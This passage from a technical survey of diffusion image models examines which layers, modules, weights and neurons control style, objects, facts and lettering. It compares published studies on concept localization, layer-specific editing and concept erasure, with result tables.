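| Stable Diffusion 1.5, OpenJourney | style | 8–9 | `up_blocks.1.attentions.1` and `.2` |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, OpenJourney | objects, facts | 6–7 | `mid_block.attentions.0` and `up_blocks.1.attentions.0` |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | style | 8–9 or 8–10 | `up_blocks.1.attentions.1` and `.2`, perhaps also `up_blocks.2.attentions.0` |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | objects | 8–10 | `up_blocks.1.attentions.1` and `.2`, `up_blocks.2.attentions.0` |
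| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | facts | 7–9 | `up_blocks.1.attentions.0` to `.2` |
| Stable Diffusion XL | style | 45–47 | `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, transformer blocks 1 to 3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | facts | 45–47 or 45–49 | `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, transformer blocks 1 to 3 or 1 to 5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | objects | 15–19 | `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`, transformer blocks 1 to 5 |

Two rows list alternatives because the paper gives different window sizes in its text and captions. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the window is two layers in the text and three in the plot's caption. For facts in Stable Diffusion XL, it is three layers in the text and five in the caption.

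In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the windows for objects, styles and facts all fall within four consecutive layers, from the middle block to the end of the next block that has cross-attention. In 2.1, the windows for facts and objects share two of their three layers, so "facts in layer 7, objects in layer 8" is a much finer distinction than the data support. XL is the only one of the four models with a wide separation. Its object window is in the downsampling half of the network and its style window is in the upsampling half, with 25 layers between them. Facts are located with objects in 1.5 but with styles in XL, so these networks may not handle facts as a single category in one place. The facts tested are all about who holds an office, and the edits mostly change a face.

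OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its locations match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. The inference seems weak to me, since light fine-tuning leaves most of a network as it was. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better comparison because its U-Net has the same layout of cross-attention layers, but its developers trained it separately and with a different text encoder. Layers 8–10 control objects in 2.1, while layers 6–7 do in 1.5. Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder could be responsible. An editor therefore can't assume that a layer number will carry over from one model to another with the same layout.

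The human check, with 92.58 per cent agreement, gives the table limited support. It covered 33 pairs of pictures for each of four models, but every altered picture came from a swap at the layers LocoGen had picked. Without swaps at other layers for comparison, the check can't show how much the chosen layers differ from the rest. The only evidence of that is the curve of CLIP scores from window to window.

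### DeepFloyd, where the name decides

DeepFloyd has 22 cross-attention layers, and no single window of layers worked for all styles or all facts. A prompt swap starting at layer 12 (`up_blocks.0.attentions.2`) worked for Van Gogh's style, and one starting at layer 16 (`up_blocks.1.attentions.2`) worked for Monet's. For facts, the swap worked from layer 12 for the president of the United States and from layer 6, in the last down block, for the British monarch. For both a cat and Snoopy, it worked from layer 3.

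Basu and colleagues say the location depends on the prompt. Their published examples suggest that it depends more specifically on the name in the prompt rather than the wording around it, since three different Van Gogh prompts (a house, a tree, and women working in a field) all responded at layer 12. If so, an editor could still work on DeepFloyd, but it would need a new search for every painter and every office. There are very few examples, however, and two painters are not enough to show how much the locations vary.

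This result is also a reason to recheck the tidy rows for the other models. LocoGen averages its scores over many prompts before it picks a window, so a painter whose style enters at unusual layers would raise the average only a little and would go unnoticed. In the Stable Diffusion models, the example pictures show the same layers affecting style for both Van Gogh and Monet, which is reassuring about those two painters.

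### The layers that control written words

Staniszewski and colleagues used 200 prompts, such as a sign that says "STOP", to find the few layers that control lettering. They paired each prompt with a copy that had a different word, and kept another 600 prompts for testing. They read the text in the images with a plain optical character recognition (OCR) tool because more capable vision-language models tended to infer the word from the scene, even when the word wasn't there.

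They tested each attention layer individually rather than in windows. In XL, layers 55, 56 and 57 responded most, which are transformer blocks 1 to 3 of `up_blocks.0.attentions.2`. In DeepFloyd it was layer 17, and in Stable Diffusion 3 it was layer 10. These layers contain 0.61 per cent of the weights in XL, 0.21 per cent in DeepFloyd and 0.23 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3. The three XL layers are adjacent, which slightly supports LocoGen's adjacency rule because the search did not require them to be.

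In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors mix with image information as they pass from block to block. The keys and values that the researchers copied from the run on the new prompt therefore already contained some information about the new image, so the swap might transfer more than a word.

A further test bears on that worry. The researchers split each prompt into a template ("A book cover with text") and a word ("Love"), and gave the located layers a prompt in which both were different. In Stable Diffusion 3 the word changed, but the picture's similarity to the new template hardly moved, from 0.443 to 0.446. In XL it went from 0.436 to 0.440. So the layers passed on the word and ignored the scene around it, at least for the kinds of scene in these templates. (One figure for Stable Diffusion 3 looks odd. Similarity to the old template fell from 0.675 to 0.599 when only the word changed, yet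 was 0.684 when the template changed too.)

They also measured what happens as the swap takes in more layers, using XL:

| Layers swapped | Match with old word | Match with new word | Change to the picture (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 17.6 |
| 55–56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 22.3 |
| 55–57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 23.4 |
| 54–63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 25.0 |
| 30 layers | 0.19 | 0.34 | 53.8 |
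| all 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 66.0 |

XL spells poorly, so even swapping the prompt in all 70 layers raises the match with the new word only to 0.34. Swapping it in just three layers raises the match to 0.32, which is 87 per cent of the gain from swapping all 70, and changes the picture about a third as much. I find this curve more convincing than any single layer number because it shows both the effect of the located layers and how little the other 67 add. A similar curve for Van Gogh's style would answer many of the doubts about LocoGen's thresholds.

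The one layer located in Stable Diffusion 3 has less effect on the spelling. On simple signs, the swap there gave a match of 0.68 with the new word. An adapted form of Prompt-to-Prompt, an older editing method that isn't confined to that layer, reached 0.90, though it altered the rest of the picture more. Other layers in the model must therefore also affect the spelling.

Staniszewski and colleagues use the located layers to filter offensive words. When a prompt asks for a sign with a slur on it, a language model suggests a harmless replacement, and only the located layers receive the new prompt. Over 400 such prompts, the average toxicity score of the words in XL's pictures was 0.003, compared with 0.222 for Safe Diffusion, a method that steers the picture away from a list of unsafe themes. Giving the new prompt to every layer lowered the score to 0.000 but changed the picture much more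 (a mean squared error of 79 instead of 48).

Rewriting the whole prompt to change the lettering in an image can also change other parts of the image. The researchers showed this by asking Stable Diffusion 3 for a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with an obscenity on it. When they replaced the obscenity with inoffensive words in the prompt for every layer, an emotion detector rated the man as less angry and more neutral. When they changed the words only in the layer for lettering, the neutral score did not rise, although in some pictures the anger shifted toward fear. The obscenity had been influencing the face through other layers.

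Swapping the prompt at the controlling layers may not fully remove a concept, because it takes away one effect of a word and can leave others in place. A painter's name probably affects a picture's content as well as its style, since captions containing "Van Gogh" often accompany images of sunflowers and cypresses. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still receives the name in 14 other layers when an editor withholds it from layers 8 and 9.

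### Ranking the blocks of diffusion transformers

A window search has to generate new images for every window position. Zarei and colleagues avoid this in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA by ranking the blocks with an attention measure recorded during normal generation. Only the top few blocks then need a prompt swap. One set of images is enough to rank any number of blocks, and the top blocks don't have to be adjacent.

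The ranking alone would prove little, because a block can pass on a lot of information about "Van Gogh" that later blocks ignore or overwrite, and a small contribution at the right moment could decide the brushwork. The swap provides causal evidence for the blocks it covers. It doesn't show that they are the smallest possible set, because the researchers add blocks in order of contribution, and one lower-ranked block might have replaced two higher-ranked ones.

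Zarei and colleagues applied the method to six kinds of concept, compared with LocoGen's three. An average over many painters can still hide differences between them, so a developer who has to remove particular artists needs the number of blocks for each.

### Why tracing and swapping pick out different layers

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, causal tracing had found causal states throughout the U-Net, but hardly any in cross-attention layers. LocoGen then found that two of the 16 cross-attention layers, where text enters the U-Net, control style in version 1.5, which has the same architecture. The results disagree partly because LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it could not have identified a residual or self-attention layer. It also leaves open how many of the other 54 layers the style depends on after the text enters.

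The rest comes from the difference between restoring a concept and withholding it. To use made-up numbers, suppose a picture looks like a Van Gogh whenever at least 70 per cent of the usual style signal gets through. Layers 8 and 9 pass on 20 per cent each, and the other 14 cross-attention layers together pass on the remaining 60 per cent.

- In a prompt swap, the experimenter withholds the name from layers 8 and 9. The other layers still deliver 60 per cent, which is too little, and the style disappears.
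- In causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts the name everywhere and restores layer 8. That delivers 20 per cent, and the style stays away. Restoring layer 9 as well would bring it to 40, still not enough.

Both results are correct, even though the same two layers are indispensable in one experiment and useless in the other. Residual layers do well in causal tracing because their activations already contain much of the unfinished picture, which has nothing to do with this sum. Basu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that knowledge is "distributed amongst a set of components" of the U-Net, but their finding largely describes where a picture can be copied from, while the 2024 result concerns where the words of the prompt enter the network.

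However, LocoGen doesn't apply the second idea consistently. For styles and objects, it looks for layers where swapping the prompt removes the old concept. For facts, it scores the picture against "Joe Biden", so it looks for layers where the swap makes a new concept appear. This tests whether the window can introduce a concept while the rest of the network receives another prompt, which is closer to restoration. The other layers interfere little in this case, since their prompt, "The President of the United States", is compatible with a picture of Biden.

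Lettering is the only one of these concepts for which the published scores measure both the loss of the old word and the appearance of the new one. It is also a hard test, because the other layers still receive the old word. Swapping the prompt at layer 55 alone lowered the match with the old word from 0.34 to 0.28 but raised the match with the new one only from 0.19 to 0.20, so disrupting a word is evidently easier than writing another. When the prompt was swapped at all three layers, both effects were nearly complete.

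The experiment on painters' styles still lacks a reverse swap, in which layers 8 and 9 would receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and the other 14 "a painting of a house". If the swirls come back, the two layers are enough to produce the style as well as being needed for it. If they don't, the other layers also contribute, as in the example with 20 and 60 per cent. The reverse swap would need no new tools and no more resources than the original experiment.

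Redundancy is a further complication. Suppose that twelve blocks of a network can pass on Van Gogh's style, and that any four of them could produce a passable Van Gogh without the others. An experimenter would have to withhold his name from at least nine blocks before the style disappeared. The number of blocks whose prompt has to be swapped would then depend on how many spare routes the style has, and would be a poor measure of how many blocks it normally uses. Van Gogh's pictures are presumably among the most frequently captioned in any training set, so spare routes would not be surprising. They would also make editing harder, because an edit that misses a few of the twelve blocks may leave enough of them to produce the style.

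## Style, layout and content in the blocks of the U-Net

Basu and colleagues looked for the layers that control one concept at a time. Users often want something broader, such as changing a picture's style while keeping its content. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 searched the U-Net for layers that would allow this. The two that worked on Stable Diffusion XL agree with each other and with LocoGen on where that model takes in style. They disagree about content, partly because "content" can mean several things.

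### A red lizard from two prompts

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) divided the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by resolution into six coarse layers, which work on 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 image positions, and ten fine layers, which work on 32 by 32 or 64 by 64. When the coarse layers received the prompt "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube.

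Voynov and colleagues built prompts from an object, a colour and a style, such as "red house, graffiti", and drew 64 random pairs. For each pair, they started with one prompt in all layers and replaced it with the other in stages, from the middle of the network outwards. At each stage they generated eight pictures per pair and used CLIP to compare them separately with the words for object, colour and style. The object changed as soon as the coarse layers had the new prompt, whereas the colour changed only once the outermost layers had it too. Style fell in between, which they attribute to the word "style" covering both shape and texture.

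This design has an advantage over LocoGen's because it gives two sets of layers different complete prompts, so a single picture shows whether one set can impose its prompt despite the other. The coarse layers can produce a house even when all the fine layers receive a prompt for a car. But the coarse layers are also nearest the middle of the network, so the experiment can't show whether their resolution or their position gives them control over the object.

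The researchers also measured how much attention each layer gives to the word for the object and the word for its appearance. They paired 50 objects with 20 adjectives and used each pair in both orders, for a total of 2,000 prompts. Using both orders was sensible because CLIP's causal mask lets the later word's embedding include information from the earlier word. Coarse layers gave relatively more attention to the object, and fine layers to the appearance. This agrees with the swap results, although attention alone doesn't show that a layer affects the picture.

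Voynov and colleagues then replaced the written prompts with learned ones. From a few photographs of an object, they trained a separate word embedding for each cross-attention layer, so that one object had 16 embeddings of 768 numbers each. Feeding a kitten's embeddings to the inner layers and a cup's to the outer ones produced something with the kitten's shape and the cup's surface. The only evidence for this mixing is pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that the layers do not separate shape from appearance perfectly.

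LocoGen locates style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in layers 8 and 9, two coarse layers that work at 16 by 16 positions. This contradicts the idea that style belongs to the fine layers. The two studies are compatible if a painter's style is partly a matter of shape, as the in-between result suggests. Colour is the attribute that depends on the outermost layers, and it is a poor proxy for style in general.

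### B-LoRA and InstantStyle

Stable Diffusion XL groups its 70 cross-attention layers into 11 attention modules. The five outer modules contain ten layers in total and work at 64 by 64 positions. The other six, in the last down block, the middle block and the first up block, contain ten layers each and work at 32 by 32 positions.

Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, tested these six inner modules, numbered 1 to 6. They gave one module a different prompt from the rest and checked which prompt's object and colour appeared in the image, using colour as a proxy for style. Across 400 pairs of prompts, modules 2 and 4 had the most influence on the object, and module 5 had the most influence on the colour.

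They used the result to decide where to fine-tune. LoRA is a method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small correction to it,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are so narrow that they contain few numbers. Frenkel and colleagues trained corrections for modules 4 and 5 together on a single image. Afterwards a user can keep the correction for module 4, to draw the same subject in another style, or the one for module 5, to apply the style to another subject. The researchers preferred module 4 to module 2 after looking at pictures made with each, so their choice of a content module rests on weaker evidence than their choice of a style module. They also compared B-LoRA with rival methods, using image similarity scores and a user study, but such comparisons rate the method as a whole and say little about whether module 4 was the right choice.

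InstantStyle takes its style from a reference picture instead of a prompt. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *InstantStyle*, built it on IP-Adapter, an add-on that turns a picture into extra keys $K'$ and values $V'$ for every cross-attention layer. The layer's output becomes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reference picture. With an ordinary IP-Adapter, the objects in the reference tend to turn up in the new picture along with its style. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero everywhere except in one module for style, `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`. They associate a different module, `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`, with layout, and a user who also wants the composition of the reference can switch that one on as well. They also trained an adapter from scratch on 4 million image-text pairs, updating only the style blocks.

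Wang and colleagues support their choice of modules with images rather than scores for each module. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt*, a November 2026 study of reference-guided stylization, later tested InstantStyle on XL and reported a style similarity of 0.43 and a prompt match of 0.24. These scores measure the finished method, not whether a neighbouring module would work as well.

### The same style block, different content blocks

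Module names are again more reliable than numbers. Wang and colleagues also call their two modules the 4th and the 6th, which matches neither way of counting XL's modules. They are the 4th and 7th counting from one, and the 3rd and 6th counting from zero. Basu and colleagues number XL's individual layers in the order down, middle, up, which gives the following layout.

| Module in Stable Diffusion XL | Layers | LocoGen | B-LoRA | InstantStyle |
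|---|---|---|---|---|
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.0` | 4–13 | | module 1 | |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` | 14–23 | objects (15–19) | module 2, strong effect on the object | layout |
| `mid_block.attentions.0` | 24–33 | | module 3 | |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` | 34–43 | | module 4, trained for content | |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` | 44–53 | style (45–47) | module 5, trained for style | style |
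| `up_blocks.0.attentions.2` | 54–63 | | module 6 | |

All three methods place style in `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`. If each result were a random choice among the six inner modules, the chance of all three agreeing would be 1 in 36. The agreement is stronger evidence because the methods are so different. LocoGen removed painters' names from prompts, B-LoRA swapped colours, and InstantStyle inserted features from a reference image. An artefact of the CLIP score might explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain all three.

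The agreement may not extend to every kind of style. *One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation* (2025) studies embroidery, which depends on the direction and texture of the thread and very little on colour. The paper compares XL's self-attention features for embroidered pictures with those for the plain designs behind them. The features differed most in four modules: `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, its neighbour `up_blocks.0.attentions.2`, and two in the down blocks. The paper concludes that no single block could capture the style. B-LoRA's test measured only colour, so it could not have revealed this.

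*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (November 2026) also departs from the consensus. Its method injects style mainly into the 20 layers of `down_blocks.2`, where LocoGen found objects and InstantStyle found layout, and only very weakly into XL's other 50 layers. This is weak evidence against the consensus, because the researchers took their grouping of layers from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without studying XL's layers, and they call the transfer preliminary.

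The disagreement about content is smaller than it appears. B-LoRA's own test found, as LocoGen did, that `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` strongly affects the object. B-LoRA chose to train a different module, but it was solving a different problem. Changing a cat into a dog requires the word to arrive early enough to affect the animal's shape, while reproducing a particular cat from a photograph requires weights that can also produce its markings. InstantStyle's "layout" concerns where things are in the picture, not what they are. A layer might be good for one of these tasks and poor for another.

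Later attempts to use B-LoRA's content module support this reading. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) reports that B-LoRA's division is too coarse to recover a subject as it would look without the style of the training image, so it divides the up blocks more finely and trains more of them. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) splits content itself into subject and background. Its subject test pairs a prompt for a woman taking a selfie with one for a man doing the same. Its background test keeps the woman but changes a plain background to a complex one. The two tests use different blocks, which would make little sense if content were a single thing that entered the U-Net at one block.

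### Resolution, the bottleneck or depth

Voynov and colleagues' results suggest that resolution explains the difference between layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each position in the 8 by 8 layer covers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. Text that enters there can make the patch part of a lizard but can't place individual scales. At 64 by 64 positions, each patch is only 8 pixels wide, small enough for texture.

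*DuoLoRA* (2025) applies the same idea to XL. Its researchers found that scaling down the weights of the low-resolution layers had less effect on content, while scaling down those of the high-resolution layers weakened the style. They reason that low-resolution layers concentrate on small, local regions, but this is backwards, since each position in such a layer covers a larger part of the picture. A bigger problem is that modules 4 and 5 in B-LoRA's numbering both work at 32 by 32 positions, yet one mainly affects the object and the other the colour, so resolution can't explain the difference. Resolution could still matter for XL's 64 by 64 layers, which Frenkel and colleagues left out of their test.

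A second possibility is that the network settles the layout by the end of the middle block, its bottleneck. The up blocks then receive that layout along with detail from the skip connections. Each down block in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 has three of these connections, according to *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025). With so much spatial information already present, text that enters at the up blocks would affect little besides how the picture is rendered. LocoGen's windows for XL fit this account well, with objects before the middle and style after it. B-LoRA's module 4 does not fit, because it comes after the middle and still strongly affects the object.

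FLUX can be used to test both explanations because its blocks form a single sequence with no bottleneck or change in resolution. *SplitFlux* (2025) reports a prompt swap in FLUX, using a detection model to evaluate content and a vision-language model to evaluate style.

| Blocks that receive the second prompt | Pictures with its content | Pictures with its style |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
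| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

In the last two rows, the second prompt goes to either blocks 20–29 or blocks 30–57. In both cases, the image takes its content from the prompt given to blocks 20–29 and its style from the prompt given to blocks 30–57. No published study of XL shows such a clean division, and this network has neither of the features meant to explain it.

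The remaining factor is depth, the number of layers before and after the point where the text enters. A change in an early layer passes through many others, which can build a new object around it. Near the end, few layers are left to reshape anything, but a change can still alter colours and surfaces. In most of the U-Nets, the layers that affect objects come before those that affect style. LocoGen's layers follow this order in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, and in B-LoRA's test both modules that affect the object come before the one that affects colour. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an exception, since its object and style windows overlap almost completely.

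Content doesn't always enter before style. Staniszewski and colleagues traced lettering to layers 55 to 57 in XL, so the words on a sign, which are content, enter after the style of a painting. Lettering is also small, and the network may determine large features before small ones, with most content near the beginning of that order and most style near the end.

In FLUX, blocks 30 to 57 make up almost half the network, so the experiment locates style far less precisely than LocoGen, which narrowed it to three layers in XL. As in Stable Diffusion 3, the swap may also transfer more than words. Style may be even less localized in other transformers. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* ranked the 38 joint-attention blocks by their relevance to style and used the top 28, almost three quarters of them.

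Stable Diffusion 1.4 could help separate depth from resolution, because it has 64 by 64 layers at both ends of the network. An experimenter could change the prompt's colour word only for the two layers at the start, and then only for the three at the end. Resolution would be the better explanation of Voynov and colleagues' result if both changes altered the colour, and depth would be if only the change at the end did.

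### How style leaks into content

Even a perfect map of the layers would not separate style from content completely, because the two overlap in pictures themselves. Van Gogh's brushwork bends the outlines of his cypresses, and a portrait in Picasso's cubist style has to move the sitter's nose. An editor who preserves every outline will therefore lose part of the style.

*Conditional Balance* (2024) deals with this by using an edge drawing to fix the shapes. The researchers generated one object in ten styles, with five pictures per style, and graded each XL layer by its sensitivity to the remaining differences. They repeated the analysis with five objects and dropped the best and worst grade for each layer. Applying a style through the top-ranked layers gave more consistent results than applying it through random ones, and the content still matched the prompt. To let a style change shapes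 as well, the method withholds the edge drawing from the layers sensitive to geometry.

How much style and content overlap also depends on the kind of art. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025) compares the regions of the picture where XL attends to the word for the subject with those where it attends to the word for the artist or movement. These regions tend to differ for figurative movements but overlap more for abstract ones. With more overlap, an editor could restyle less of the picture without affecting the subject.

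Colour often belongs to the object, but B-LoRA tends to learn it as part of the style. A goldfish drawn with only the content correction, for example, may no longer be gold. Frenkel and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the subject less recognizable. They also report that things in the background of a training image can end up in the learned style.

Changing a colour through the style side of the network can also affect more than the intended object. *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) tests an intervention in the cross-attention of XL's `up_blocks.0` on 220 prompts with five seeds each. On a standard scale of colour difference, the intervention moved the object 0.155 closer to the target colour and the background 0.157 closer, so a block can control colour without controlling which object receives it. One of the paper's scores was 0.008 higher for this block than for `down_blocks.2`,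 which fits the idea that colour enters in the up blocks.

The most direct measurement of leakage is in Semmo's *Local Content-Style Control for Diffusion-based Image Stylization* (2026), which turns the strength of content and style into maps so that a user can set both separately for each part of a picture. The style comes from an IP-Adapter, and the content comes from ControlNet, an add-on that feeds the original photograph into the network through a separate route. Semmo tested the maps on 300 combinations of content, style and random seed, and measured how far each change moved the edges and texture of a region back toward the photograph.

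| Change in the region | Edges | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| content strength from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| style strength from 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| style strength from 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.063 |

Reducing the style hardly affected the edges, but strengthening the content changed the texture almost three quarters as much as the larger reduction in style did. In this system, content therefore affects texture much more than style affects edges, probably because the photograph brings its own textures. The picture also changed outside the region, and far from it the change was 26 to 33 per cent as large as inside.

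The experiment behind these numbers doesn't test the division between blocks, since all 11 adapter modules carried style. Semmo writes that B-LoRA independently confirms InstantStyle's finding that XL's blocks specialize. That is fair for the style block, but the two methods use different blocks for content and layout.

Developers have tried to reduce leakage through training as well as layer choice. B-LoRA learns its two corrections together, so either can pick up what belongs in the other. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) therefore trains the content correction first and freezes it before training the style correction. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) uses markers in the prompt to send content and style to separate sets of layers, and confines each kind of update to its own set. In addition to using a style block, the original InstantStyle subtracts the content features from the reference picture, a step that *InstantStyle-Plus*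 (2024) omits for convenience.

Such methods can work well while revealing little about the original model. If a developer trains a style only in certain layers, the style will be in those layers whether or not the original model used them for style. Evidence about the original model has to come from interventions on its unchanged weights, and for content those interventions point to more than one block.

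## Scoring single weights, neurons and attention heads

Layers 8 and 9, which control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, contain almost four million key and value weights, and removing one painter's style presumably doesn't require changing all of them. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller parts: single weights, neurons (single entries in a layer's output vector) and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer). They can't test these one by one as LocoGen tests layers, because zeroing each of the U-Net's 860 million weights in turn, at one picture per second, would take 27 years for a single prompt. Instead, they estimate which parts matter using a score that is quick to compute, then intervene on only the highest-ranked ones to get causal evidence.

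### Weight times gradient

*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) scores every weight with a method called CAD. It needs a function $J(c, w)$ that measures how strongly a network with weights $w$ produces the concept $c$. A weight's score should be the amount by which $J$ falls when that weight is set to zero.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights after a set $S$ of them has become zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $J$ as a straight line near the current weights, gives

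$$J(c,w) - J(c,\tilde w) \;\approx\; \sum_{i} (w_i - \tilde w_i)\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} \;=\; \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

Weights outside $S$ don't change, so they drop out of the sum. For weights in $S$, $\tilde w_i$ is zero and the difference is $w_i$, so each weight's score is the weight times its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so zeroing it should lower $J$ by 0.1. A weight of −0.5 with the same gradient scores −0.1, so zeroing it should strengthen the concept. One forward and one backward pass give all the gradients.

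To erase a concept, Nguyen and colleagues use

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \rVert^2,$$

the average squared difference between the noise predictions with an empty prompt and with the concept. (They hold the empty-prompt prediction fixed when taking the gradient.) If $J$ falls to zero, the word "parachute" changes nothing, and guidance has no difference to multiply.

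The linear approximation is only reliable for small changes. The researchers zeroed 1,000 small random sets of weights and found a good correlation between the predicted and actual changes in $J$. But most weights in a random set have scores near zero, whereas CAD removes those with the most extreme scores, where the approximation is most likely to fail, so the generated images are a better test.

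### Zeroing one weight in a thousand

Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the top 0.1 per cent of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of ten object classes. They generated 500 pictures per class and ran an image classifier, ResNet50, on them. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which ResNet50 recognized the object, with UCE, a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers, for comparison.

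| Erased class | That class, unedited | CAD | UCE | Other nine classes, unedited | CAD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 98.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Golf ball | 95.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
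| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 |

The other nine classes serve as a control. Zeroing the weights for golf balls almost eliminates golf balls and lowers the other classes' scores by three percentage points, so the weights must be fairly specific to golf balls. Zeroing the weights for garbage trucks lowers the other classes' scores by more, almost 14 points. The researchers hypothesized that removing a concept's weights would leave other concepts unaffected. The average loss of seven points contradicts the strict version of this hypothesis, and they acknowledge that some weights probably serve several concepts. They also found that Rembrandt's and Caravaggio's styles are similar enough that erasing one could affect the other.

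These figures come from feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately and do not receive the prompt directly. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed weights in the cross-attention layers instead, accuracy on the erased class still averaged 25 per cent, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 42 per cent. They conclude that the weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled.

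Yet UCE edits the cross-attention layers and does hardly any damage to other classes. The two results are compatible because a single weight in a key or value matrix is used to process every word of every prompt, so zeroing it affects them all. Small, coordinated changes to many weights can alter the result for "church" and nearly cancel out for other words. Cross-attention may therefore be a good place to edit a concept, even though deleting individual weights there works poorly.

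### Spread over layers, concentrated in few weights

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localized in a small number of parameters, and contrast this with the 2023 finding by Basu and colleagues that it is distributed across the U-Net. Both claims can be true. The feed-forward layers of this U-Net contain about 150 million weights, so 0.1 per cent of them is about 150,000. Those could be spread over every block while 99.9 per cent of the weights in each block stay unchanged.

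CAD spreads out the weights it removes by limiting how many it can take from each row of each matrix, so it could never select a large cluster in one layer. The experiment supports a claim about how few weights an editor needs to remove, but leaves open whether the most important ones are close together. Counting the highest-scoring weights in each layer, without the limit, would address that.

Changing a few weights can break a concept even if those weights don't store all of it. Attackers with full access to a model can search for a prompt that brings an erased concept back. After CAD had erased churches, two such attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiff, succeeded in 40 and 48 per cent of cases. After it had erased parachutes, they succeeded in 46 and 56 per cent. Several rival erasure methods did worse, and the researchers take CAD's relative robustness as further support for localization. But a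 prompt can't supply knowledge of what a parachute looks like, so the remaining weights must still have contained much of it.

How much an editor has to remove also varies between models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier still recognized a church in 38 per cent of pictures after the edit. In Stable Diffusion XL, zeroing at most 0.03 per cent of the weights reduced nudity detections by 87 per cent on one set of prompts, compared with 69 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

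### Weights that hold a concept back

Some weights have negative scores, so removing them should make a concept appear more often. To find them, Nguyen and colleagues changed $J$ to the negative of the model's ordinary training loss on five real photographs of the class. After they zeroed the weights with the lowest scores, the classifier recognized cassette players in 27.6 per cent of pictures instead of 7.2, and chain saws in 98.2 per cent instead of 69.0. In both cases, accuracy on the other classes fell by three or four percentage points. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition of parachutes rose from 63.2 to 96.4 per cent, but recognition of cassette players rose only from 15.6 to 18.6.

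Negative scores are unsurprising, because unless a network is perfectly tuned to cassette players, setting some of its weights to zero would reduce its loss on photographs of them. The procedure is also close to ordinary training, which would adjust the weights to reduce the same loss. The size of the effect is more interesting, because a crude change to a few weights produced it.

A further experiment in the paper's appendix makes it harder to infer storage from erasure. Instead of zeroing the positive weights, the researchers doubled the negative ones. Average accuracy on the target class fell to 3.5 per cent, and on the other classes to 70.6 per cent, about the same as with zeroing. An editor can thus suppress an object while leaving untouched every weight that CAD identifies as producing it. (Tripling the negative weights erased the object almost completely but cut the other classes to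 35.8 per cent.)

### Neurons in the layers that control style

In 2024, Basu and colleagues searched for individual neurons within the layers that LocoGen had selected for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The key and value vectors in these layers have 1,280 entries each, and the researchers treated each entry as a neuron. They recorded each neuron's value at the last subject token in prompts that name a painter and in the same prompts without the name. They ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures how far apart the two groups of values are relative to their spread. Keys and values depend only on the text, so they could rank the neurons without any images.

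They switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons (2 to 8 per cent) during generation for Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí, Picasso and the contemporary artists Jeremy Mann and Greg Rutkowski. The pictures' CLIP scores against "style of" plus the artist's name fell, and more of the style disappeared as they switched off more neurons. Image quality also declined, which they attribute to neurons that also carry other visual attributes.

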